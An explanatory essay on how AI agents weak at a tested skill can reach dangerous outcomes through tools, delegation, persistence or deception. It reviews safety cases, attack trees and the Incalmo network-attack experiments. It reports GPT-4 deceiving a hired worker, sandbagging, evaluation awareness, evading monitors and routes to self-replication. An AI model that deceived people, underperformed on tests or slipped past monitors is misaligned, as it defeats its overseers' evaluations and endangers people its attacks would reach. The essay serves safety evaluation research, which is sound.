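# Capability substitution: how an AI agent weak at a tested skill can reach the same dangerous outcome another way

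## What dangerous capability tests measure and what a low score is taken to show

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups also run some. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and which safeguards to put around it. Many of the tests score a single skill. If a model does badly at writing software exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software), people usually conclude that it can't cause the harm connected with exploits.

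Capability substitution occurs when an AI system, or a person using it, causes the same harm through a different skill or resource from the one the test measured. The harm can therefore happen even when the low score is accurate and the model is poor at the tested skill.

Suppose a landlord tests whether a tenant could get into the locked flat upstairs by handing over a set of lock picks. The tenant tries for an hour and fails. This shows that the tenant can't pick the lock, but the tenant could still borrow a drill (tools), pay a locksmith (delegation), try all two hundred keys in the caretaker's drawer (persistence), or lie to the neighbour who has the spare key (social engineering, or getting people to do something by deceiving or pressuring them). These are the four forms of capability substitution, and they can overlap. A tenant who lies to the locksmith uses both delegation and social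 engineering.

An AI agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools, can in principle use all four. It can run existing software instead of writing its own, pass part of the job to another model or a hired person, keep trying long after a human would have stopped, or deceive someone. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 deceived a hired worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. Delegation is a normal thing for an agent to do. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, includes "delegating tasks to other agents" in its definition of an AI agent.

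### The main kinds of test

Testing for dangerous capabilities became a distinct field in 2023, when Toby Shevlane and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They distinguished the harm a model could do from its inclination to do it, and listed capabilities worth testing for, including cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and acquiring weapons. They also noted that a model might outsource a capability to people or other AI systems, which is capability substitution, though they didn't use the term. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind piloted such tests on the company's Gemini 1.0 models, covering persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and obtain resources) and reasoning about itself. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

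Question sets are the simplest kind of test. The model answers questions on a subject such as virology, and a program or an expert marks the answers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides tasks into closed-ended ones, where the model picks from fixed options, and open-ended ones, where it must produce something new. Question sets of both kinds measure what the model can put into words.

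A single-skill task tests whether the model can do one particular thing. In cybersecurity, the standard form is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver has to find a "flag", usually a random string hidden in a target system. Scoring is automatic because the solver either finds the flag or doesn't. Agent tasks are longer, and the model chooses many of the intermediate steps itself. It works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Carro and colleagues count the tools and the token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write) among the background conditions of an evaluation. A score from an agent task therefore applies to the model with the tools and budget it had in the test, and is weak evidence of what the same model could do with more of either.

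Trials with people measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers assign some participants to work with the AI system and others to work without it, and compare the results. Carro and colleagues define capability evaluation to exclude studies that treat the AI's help as an "intervention" and measure its effect in real-world settings. These trials also differ from capability evaluations in practice, because a participant who gets bad advice from the model can look the matter up elsewhere or try again, so the result includes some substitution.

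The other test formats leave less room for substitution. Multiple-choice questions leave none. Capture-the-flag challenges leave a little, because the flag counts however the solver gets it, but designers usually build the target around one flaw, and it contains no people to deceive. Agent tasks vary widely, depending on whether the evaluators give the agent internet access, other models to call on, and time.

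### The inability argument, step by step

Before a low score can support a decision, someone has to argue that it means the system is safe enough. The most explicit form of this argument is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI researchers borrowed the method much later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketched what an early safety case for an AI model might look like. The sketch was built on an inability argument, the claim that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

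Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked this out in detail for cyberattacks. The authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood kind of safety argument, and they observed that developers were already relying on it, often without spelling it out. Reduced to its skeleton, the argument has four steps:

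1. The harm requires a certain capability.
2. Performance on a test task (a "proxy task") stands for that capability.
3. The model fails the task.
4. So the model lacks the capability, and the harm is out of reach.

The template's top claim is that the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split attacks into conventional and novel ones. The developer tests only for conventional attacks and relies on monitoring after release to deal with novel ones, which nobody can list in advance. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each with a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. The worked example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little security knowledge, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who uses the AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. Uplift occurs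 only if the AI system raises this person to the level of a higher-tier actor, the lowest of which is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

As a proxy, Goemans and colleagues propose two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one for discovering flaws and one for exploiting them. The pass marks would depend on how well different kinds of people do unaided. The developer then runs the evaluation, shows that the AI system does not enable non-experts to pass, and adds evidence that the testing was thorough.

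Capability substitution breaks the argument at step 1. The harm may not require *this* capability, in which case steps 2 and 3 can be beyond reproach and the conclusion still doesn't follow. (Goemans and colleagues happen to use the word "substitution" for step 2, where a claim about a test takes the place of a claim about the real world. That is a separate, older use of the word in safety engineering.)

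The template makes Step 1 part of its claim that the proxy tasks are adequate, rather than stating it separately. It defines the tasks as adequate if failure in *either* suite implies that the risk model is of no concern. This makes sense if an attacker must both discover a flaw and exploit it, and must depend on the AI system for both, but not if the attacker can get one of the two elsewhere. For instance, many flaws are already public, and a person who starts from one of those does not need a model that is good at discovery.

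The template does leave some room for this. Spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one person) is among its examples of ways to do harm, so a developer could give social engineering its own risk model and tests. Goemans and colleagues also recommend automated tests of agents, because a skilled attacker could build an agent from the model and get further with it than by chatting. They concede that the scores may not represent the full breadth of real-world capability because of interaction effects. They come closest to discussing capability substitution in a footnote about a model that cannot learn to do a task the way its trainers demonstrate, but finds another working strategy that the evaluators had not thought of.

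The template's guidance on which risk models to test seems harder to defend. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities, and reason that a system that cannot enable these is unlikely to be a high concern elsewhere. This assumes that AI systems acquire skills in the same order as people do over a career. The order is a fair approximation for people, since few security professionals with ten years' experience fail at what apprentices can do. But an AI agent could well be worse than an apprentice at one skill while being far more persistent than any professional. Goemans and colleagues include "Have we identified all relevant risk models?" in their list of open problems, and describe this kind of uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. To answer that question, a developer would have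 to map the alternative routes to each harm, as security engineers do with attack trees, and look for steps that every route shares.

### Two other reasons why a low score can mislead

Two other problems, which people often mention alongside capability substitution, also lead to low scores and unwarranted reassurance. Unlike substitution, both undermine the inference from a failed task to the conclusion that the model lacks the capability.

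Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance out of it. An elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what it could do at the same skill with better elicitation. In the locked-flat example, the tenant would have picked the lock with better picks and an afternoon's practice. According to Goemans and colleagues, thorough elicitation involves trying many prompts, adding tools and scaffolds, training the model further on examples of the task, and stopping only when no spurious failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns. These steps can raise a score dramatically. Goemans and colleagues also match the required effort to the attacker being considered, so a test of the risk from novices can use less elicitation than a test of the risk from a nation state.

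Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, as when a model hides a skill because it is being tested. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues treated this as hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They proposed checking for it by training the model on successful examples, since it would be hard for a model to keep hiding a skill through such training. Developers now take the possibility more seriously. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes a separate claim about a form of sandbagging in the safety argument of its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The report also lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is in a test, may be more common than the company believes.

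Better elicitation closes the first gap, and further training may expose sandbagging. Neither helps much with capability substitution, because the low score is correct and measuring the same skill more carefully would only confirm it.

Tools blur the boundary between substitution and better elicitation. If evaluators give a model a program for inspecting code and its score at finding flaws goes up, most people would call that better elicitation. If the model downloads a finished exploit and never looks for a flaw, it has replaced the skill. Other cases fall in between, and how to classify them depends on how the evaluators defined the skill.

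### Do official thresholds describe skills or outcomes?

A test result matters in practice when it helps determine whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of risk or capability at which a developer has promised to act. Song and colleagues note that developers and regulators often define these thresholds through measurable indicators such as model evaluations. However, the published wording mostly describes outcomes.

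Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, the lower one covers a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The words "or obtain" bring in routes that involve no laboratory skill. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes it as the point at which a well-resourced team could substitute the model for the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy one.

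OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) similarly defines its biology threshold as meaningful help that enables novices to create known threats. A model can meet its "High" threshold for cybersecurity either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, which is close to an outcome, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, which is a pair of skills. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines its misuse thresholds by uplift that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) instead asks developers to define risk tiers by model capabilities, though it lets them add other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself.

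The evidence developers use to show that a model is below a threshold is a bigger problem than the thresholds themselves. A company can define a threshold in terms of an outcome, then report that its model is below it based on tests that measured skills. Song and colleagues use "validity" to mean how well an assessment measures what it claims to measure. The validity of these tests is in doubt, however precise their scores are.

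### How much the argument still decides

Inability arguments are still important, even with models as capable as the current ones. Anthropic's August report covers the risk that its models might cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by acting on aims their developers did not intend. The company rated this risk as low, up from very low in its previous report. The first of the eight claims in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which is an inability claim. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

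METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Still, if limited capability is the main support for the conclusion, a way for a model to cause the same harm despite those limits would remove most of that support.

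In other areas, low scores are disappearing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated: models now score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. METR (2026) had the same problem in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not put an upper bound on its capabilities from the tests. METR still judged the model likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on trends across earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it had observed. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poorly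 which measures of success to focus on.

This is still an inability argument, but it rests on judgment about what the model lacks, and people can supply what is missing. A company's own researchers can choose the measures of success and leave the rest to the model, which would fall short of full automation but could still speed up research considerably. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

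In biology, too, high scores have accompanied a finding of inability. Anthropic states in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its Fable 5 model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In a reply reprinted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people with biology. Yet Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons, and in November 2026 it concluded the same about Mythos 5.2. Both the high scores and the finding can be right, because designing and deploying a novel weapon takes much more than doing well on certain tasks. The finding therefore depends on a view about which other steps are necessary and who could carry them out. According to MCNAIR, the evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from both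 human-run and automated evaluations, and the newest automated test for this threshold that the group knew of, an RNA design task, dated from May.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews new AI models, agreed with the judgment on Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. A few weeks later, discussing advances in codebreaking in *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz objected to listing beforehand what AI will be able to do, and wrote that anyone who relies on such a list "is reasoning from a bad premise". A set of dangerous capability tests is such a list. It may be a good one, but a developer who infers safety from it also assumes that it includes every route that works.

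## When a low score can rule out an outcome

To judge whether a failed test rules out a harm, an evaluator has to know the other ways of causing it. Security engineers map these with an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) illustrates the method with a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so the tree joins them with an OR. Steps that are all required are joined with an AND. To overhear the combination, for instance, the thief has to listen in on the owner's conversation and also get the owner to say the combination.

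The analyst marks each of the lowest branches as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR branch is possible if any branch below it is possible, and an AND branch only if all of them are. In Schneier's example, two attacks remain possible, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, an email encryption program. Someone who wants to read a message can record the victim's keystrokes or alter the program on the victim's computer, and both are much easier than breaking the encryption. The choice between 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit keys, which users worried about, therefore hardly mattered.

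Engineers were drawing similar trees for accidents long before 1999. A fault tree has a system failure at the top and the failures of single components at the bottom. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island led the nuclear industry to start calculating its risks this way. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, so the agency avoided such calculations until after it lost the Challenger shuttle in 1986.

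*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) covers both kinds of tree, since both join events through AND and OR gates and analysts can study them with the same methods. One method is to find the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a set of steps that together bring about the outcome, and it is minimal if removing any step would leave a set that no longer does. In an attack tree, each minimal cut set is a route to the outcome with no unnecessary steps. The outcome occurs if any one route is completed (OR), and completing a route requires every step in it (AND).

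Failing a step rules out the outcome only if it is a shared step, meaning that every route needs it and it therefore belongs to every minimal cut set. An outcome may have no shared step. *BFL* (2022), which presents a formal language for reasoning about fault trees, includes a tree with two minimal cut sets of two events each and no event in common. Preventing any single event leaves the other cut set intact, so an engineer must prevent at least one event from each to guarantee safety.

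### An example with numbers

Suppose an attacker wants to steal data from a company's network. The attacker can get in with a new exploit, which has a 0.05 chance of working, or by deceiving an employee, which has a 0.20 chance. Once inside, the attacker has to reach the machine that holds the data (0.5) and then extract the data (0.8). The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the chances are independent and that the attacker tries both ways in.

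The chance that both ways in fail is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so the chance that at least one works is 0.24. The chance of the whole theft is 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.096. Changing one skill at a time gives the following results.

| Change | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.096 |
| Exploits never work | 0.08 |
| Deceiving staff never works | 0.02 |
| Onward movement never works | 0 |
| Exploits always work | 0.40 |

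If an AI model fails every exploit test, the risk falls by only a sixth, because the attacker can still deceive someone. Failure at onward movement reduces the risk to zero, because both routes need that step. A high score can also mislead. In the last row, a model with a perfect score on exploits completes only four thefts in ten, because it can still fail at the later steps.

### What repeated attempts do to a small chance

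A score of zero shows only that something hasn't worked yet. If an attack has a probability p of working on one target, it fails on all of k independent targets with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.004 and 600 targets, the chance of at least one success is about 91%, but an evaluator who ran the same attack ten times would see no success 96% of the time. Real attackers do work through long lists of targets, as in a campaign against FortiGate firewalls.

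Under the formula, more attempts always raise the risk unless p is exactly zero. The result also depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the attacker's method is sound. If it is, it works on 40% of targets; otherwise, it never works. The average chance per target is still 0.004, but the chance of at least one success over 600 targets is about 0.01 instead of 0.91. This lower probability doesn't reduce the expected number of break-ins, which is 2.4 in both cases, because a sound method would succeed against about 240 targets.

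Distinguishing a very small success rate, p, from zero takes a very large number of test runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, found that 76 of 128 tasks stayed unsolved in all 16 runs. Some of those tasks may be beyond the agent. But a task that an agent solves one time in ten will go unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time. Even 16 straight failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 17%. An evaluator would need about 750 straight failures to show that p is below 0.004, and nearly 180,000 to show that an attacker with 600 independent targets has less than a 1% chance of any success.

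How much retries help an attacker also depends on what happens after a failure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k runs as an optimistic bound on its ability, and the share that it solves every time as a pessimistic bound. For a dangerous capability, the "optimistic" bound is the worrying one, and it is the relevant one if the attacker can retry freely. If the first failed attempt alerts the defenders, reliability matters more, and an agent that succeeds one time in twenty is much less useful to the attacker.

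### The trouble with multiplying sub-task scores

Some tasks are so long that an agent never completes them, so every full run scores zero. In their 2024 tests of Gemini, Phuong and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the chance of success on such tasks. They divided a task into milestones, started the agent from a prepared position at each one, and combined the success rates. In its simplest form, the estimate is the chance of reaching the first milestone, multiplied by the chance of reaching the second given the first, and so on to the last.

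Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this estimate against actual success rates. They chose ten tasks that agents, mostly running GPT-4o, could sometimes complete, and compared 100 full runs of each task with 100 samples per milestone. When they counted a full run as a success only if the agent hit every milestone in the set order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When they counted any run that ended in the right answer, the estimate was consistently too low, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks.

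The estimate is too low because the product counts only one route. In the data theft example, an evaluator who tests only the exploit route gets 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02, about a fifth of the true figure. Højmark and colleagues deliberately picked tasks whose steps depend on one another, which should have favoured the milestone method, but the agents still found enough other routes to make its estimates too low. GPT-4o is long out of date, but the bias comes from the arithmetic and would be larger for a model that can find more alternative routes.

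A second method from Phuong and colleagues has a similar flaw. At each step, an expert picks the most promising of several suggestions from the model, and the evaluator converts the amount of help the expert gave into a probability of success. The formula gives each step a probability of at most one half, even if the expert takes the model's first suggestion. An agent that completed ten steps on its first suggestions would therefore score at most 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low on every task and bore little relation to the true success rates.

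Multiplying sub-task scores can also overestimate an agent's chance of completing the whole task, and therefore how dangerous it is. A prepared starting position is usually clean, often because a person wrote it, whereas an agent that has worked its way to the same point may have made mistakes or used up much of its token budget. Suppose an agent passes each of two steps 80% of the time from a clean start, which gives a product of 64%. If half of its successes at step one leave it in a worse position, from which it passes step two only 30% of the time, its actual chance of passing both steps is 44%.

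The product also doesn't account for repeated attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a record of nothing but failures proves about a long campaign of attempts, and finds that it depends on how much progress each failure erases. Suppose a task has four steps, and an agent has a 5% chance of passing a step on each try and 100 tries in total across the steps. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it has to pass all four steps in a row and finishes about 0.06% of the time, compared with about 74% if it keeps its progress.

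Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a record from the Gemini tests, in which two models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Under their assumptions, if each failure resets the task, the record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the risk of completion is at most 1% for up to 169 tries. A computer-assisted proof raises that limit to 185. If progress lasts between tries, the limit is only 10. Many computer intrusions are closer to this second case, since a stolen password keeps working until someone changes it.

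Even the figure of 10 assumes that the four milestones are the only way to the goal, and that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. A shared cause can make the second assumption false. If two steps both depend on the same hidden fact, and that fact is favourable 30% of the time, the agent passes both steps 30% of the time, while multiplying the two pass rates would give 9%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test itself can't check either assumption.

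Developers and researchers still build risk scores from sub-tasks because whole outcomes are hard to test. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a score, based on 29 tests, for how close a model is to operating beyond effective human control. One test estimates whether a model could copy itself to other machines. It combines the model's success rates on sub-tasks such as retrieving its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying files between machines and starting the copy.

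If an agent scores 100% on four sub-tasks and zero on a fifth, the average of its scores is 80% and the product is zero. The average can help compare models, but it isn't the probability of any outcome. A score of zero is correct if every way of replicating requires the fifth sub-task, and wrong if the agent can get around it. For example, an agent built on a publicly released model could download the weights instead of retrieving its own copy. Evaluators can't tell which case applies from sub-task scores alone. They also need a map of the possible routes, or a test in which the agent chooses its own.

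Huang and colleagues average the results within each of three factors (misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and the ability to evade monitoring), then multiply the three averages, on the grounds that loss of control requires all three factors. Across 13 models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models carried out a harmful action undetected in 400 simulated cases. This is good evidence that the score ranks models sensibly, although the simulation shared some of the score's structure, because a case counted only if the model both did the harmful thing and evaded the monitor. The correlation was weaker, at 0.57, across individual models and scenarios. The scores also aren't probabilities. They ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, while one model, Qwen3.5-27B, had a failure rate of 32% in the simulations.

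Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object to scoring every risk by multiplying the same factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, because different routes to a catastrophe require different things. A person can do severe harm with a model that has little autonomy, but a formula that multiplies by autonomy would put that risk near zero. Huang and colleagues avoid this mistake by limiting their score to one kind of outcome, but anyone who used the score as a general measure of danger would make the same mistake.

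### The case for real bottlenecks

A skill test can still show that an outcome is unlikely, because an outcome can't be more likely than a step it requires. If onward movement works one time in a hundred, the data theft works at most one time in a hundred, however good the attacker is at everything else and however the steps depend on each other. Over k attempts, the chance of at least one success is at most k times that. The evaluator needs good reason to believe that every route includes this step, but doesn't need to list the routes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues rely on the same property, so their method still gives a valid bound if evaluators test only some of the mandatory milestones and assume that the agent always passes the rest.

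People who defend skill tests can point to steps that look mandatory. A biological weapon requires physical material, which text can't replace. Someone also has to do the laboratory work. In a 2026 trial, AI help made no significant difference to novices' laboratory results, which is some evidence that hands-on skill is a bottleneck. A cyberattacker needs access to a machine before malicious software can damage it.

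Huang and colleagues' results suggest that hazardous knowledge is no longer the bottleneck. Scores on hazardous chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge ranged only from 0.58 to 0.74 across the models they tested, whereas scores on autonomous work and cyberattacks varied much more. The smallest model, Qwen3-14B, had about as much hazardous knowledge as the others but did much worse at execution. Evaluators could therefore still learn something useful about a model from a low execution score when they no longer could from knowledge questions.

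The more broadly an analyst defines a step, the more likely it is to be mandatory, but the harder it is to test as a skill. Every route to a biological attack includes having the biological agent, though not necessarily growing it, because someone might steal or buy it. Whether someone can get the agent depends on suppliers, laboratory security and the law at least as much as on the AI model. The narrow skills that evaluators can test easily tend to be at the bottom of the tree, where alternatives are most common.

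Whether a step is a bottleneck also depends on the attacker. Schneier advised analysts to ask who they are worried about, since a bored graduate student won't usually resort to bribery or blackmail and organised crime might. Hands-on laboratory skill is a barrier for a person working alone with $1,000, but a group with enough money can hire someone who has it, if it can find a willing person and avoid detection. Limits on money and contacts remove branches from the tree, so inability arguments are more convincing for weak attackers than for strong ones. But AI can put branches back, for example by making tailored deception cheap enough for the lone attacker.

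A skill test can therefore put an upper limit on a risk if every route open to a particular attacker needs the skill, the attacker can't get it elsewhere, and the score is low enough that success is unlikely even over the expected number of attempts. The test doesn't measure the first two conditions, so a developer who relies on them needs separate evidence.

### Can evaluators find every route?

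In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that anyone can supply this evidence. They argue that tests can show that a model has at least a certain capability but can't put an upper limit on it. Part of their case is that better elicitation can raise a model's score. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of memory flaws. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

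Barnett and Thiergart argue that to rule out misuse, evaluators have to find every route a malicious person could exploit, and they consider it "extremely likely" that current evaluations miss important ones. They expect the problem to grow because models learn from different material than people do. A model trained on genetic data, for instance, might notice biological threats that no human expert has thought of. A model that can pick up new skills as it works has no fixed set of capabilities for evaluators to list.

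Evaluators don't need to list every route if they can identify a step that all routes share, but they may be wrong that the step is shared. In the data theft example, onward movement looked mandatory because the tree had only two routes. A deceived employee who already has the data could email it to the attacker, who would then never need to enter the network. If that works 3% of the time, an agent incapable of onward movement still poses a risk of 0.03, not the zero shown in the table. Barnett and Thiergart's objection therefore applies to shared steps too, though it is weaker when the definition of the outcome requires the step than when an analyst judges from experience that the step is necessary.

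Another reply is that an incomplete tree can still be good enough. Schneier recommended giving the tree to other people to add to, over several months if necessary, and accepted that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". Nuclear engineers can't prove that their fault trees are complete either. But nobody directs component failures, whereas an attacker looks for a branch that the defenders have missed, so a small omission is more serious in an attack tree than in a fault tree.

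A more promising reply is to have testers search for routes to the outcome, then assess whether they are better at finding them than the likely attackers. The Alignment Forum post *when does capability elicitation bound risk* gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors who play the attacker. The team probably has more people than all the likely lone-wolf terrorists together, and its members are probably more skilled. They can also read the same published research on getting more out of models. If they can't cause the harm with the model, a lone attacker probably can't either. The developer has to repeat the exercise as methods improve and keep the model's weights secure so that nobody can modify the model outside the developer's control.

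Barnett and Thiergart partly agree. They accept that testers who outperform attackers could in principle assess misuse risk, and that today's evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but they doubt that evaluators can match a state with specialised expertise. A red team also has to follow the law, however many contractors it has. If it may not deceive strangers, buy stolen passwords or bribe an employee, it could be weaker on those routes than a criminal with much less technical skill. And if the developer gives the team a fixed exploit task, the comparison doesn't cover other routes at all.

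The comparison is also harder when the concern is the agent itself. A developer can compare a red team's labour and skills with those of human attackers, but has no similar baseline for an agent acting on its own aims. According to the Alignment Forum post, models may do better with strategies that people wouldn't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. A team that looks for the routes a person would take could easily overlook one that is too tedious for a person but not for an agent.

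## Experiments that give an agent tools or other models

Researchers can test whether a missing skill protects anyone by keeping the model the same and changing the help it gets. If the model fails alone but succeeds with a helper, its weakness won't stop an attacker who has that helper. In simulated attacks on computer networks, such help can make a large difference.

### A toolkit for attacking networks

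In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can carry out attacks that cross many computers, like the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. They built MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 computers each. An algorithm generated 30 of them, and the researchers designed the other ten by hand, including a replica of the Equifax network. Each network contains critical assets, which are databases to copy or machines to take over. An attacker gets five tries at each network, of up to 75 minutes each, and succeeds if it captures at least one critical asset in any of them.

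Existing systems did badly. In most of them, the model types commands into a terminal on a machine with standard security tools, reads the output and types the next command. The best such set-up, a plain terminal with instructions that the researchers wrote with an expert's help, succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks when running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. With Incalmo, the researchers' own toolkit, the same model succeeded on 37, including 28 where it succeeded in all five tries. The terminal set-up did not succeed in all five tries on any network. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15.

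The model captured every critical asset on only nine networks and at least half the assets on 21, so the figure of 37 makes it look more thorough than it was. The terminal set-up captured no more than 24% of the assets on any network.

Before designing the toolkit, Singer and colleagues compared logs of failed attacks with reference solutions. With the terminal set-up, models completed only 1–30% of the tasks in the solution, depending on the model and the network. On the two networks where this set-up did best, 47–90% of what the models tried was irrelevant to the goal. Even when a task was relevant, the models often got the commands wrong. They also used unreliable methods to keep control of captured machines, so errors accumulated as the attack moved through the network. Output from earlier commands also piled up in the text the models had to keep track of.

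With Incalmo, the model plans the attack by choosing from five kinds of task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, instead of writing commands itself. Specialist programs with no AI in them carry out each task. Other parts of the toolkit record what the attacker has learned, keep control of captured machines, and work out which paths through the network are open.

Most of the networks have only one successful path, so the toolkit usually doesn't open a new one. The attacker takes the same steps as before, but a program now performs the ones the model used to get wrong. Being weak at a step that every path requires therefore doesn't stop the attacker if a tool can do that step.

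### Which parts of the toolkit mattered

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo to see how much each contributed. They ran these ablations on ten of the networks with ten different models.

| Set-up | Networks where the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full toolkit | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Planner can't consult the records or the map of open paths | 1 to 5 fewer |
| Planner has 19 small operations instead of the five high-level tasks | 0 of 10 for every model |

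The last row is the most informative. The models still failed when they had to combine the 19 small operations, even though these included ready-made exploits and mirrored the steps that the specialist programs use. Poor exploit writing therefore explains only part of the original failures, because the models also needed someone to package the operations into larger units.

Having the Incalmo toolkit mattered more than the size of the model. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while larger models with only a terminal succeeded on two. On the Equifax replica, Sonnet 4 copied a single file with a terminal, while the much smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 copied all the databases with Incalmo.

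In another test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the work of specialist programs in attacks on three networks. The attack failed on every network when the model replaced all five programs, but succeeded on all three when it replaced only the program that moves between machines. Sonnet 3.5 could evidently do some of the specialist work, so the failures came from having to do all of it. A test of its ability to move between machines would have been a poor guide to whether the whole attack would work.

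For *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) read the logs of 200 failed runs by five systems for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning, such as forgetting a password found earlier or committing too soon to one line of attack. Adding the missing tool instructions to one system raised its score on short web tasks from 27% to 38%. But on a five-machine network that required long chains of steps, 79% of failures persisted even with better tools.

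The two sets of findings are compatible, because Incalmo did some of the planning too. It stored what the attacker had found and could recommend the next move. Its high-level tasks also replaced a long chain of commands with a short one. Other software can also supply part of the planning. When Deng and colleagues gave agents a way to estimate how difficult each line of attack would be, the rate of planning failures fell from 58% to 27%.

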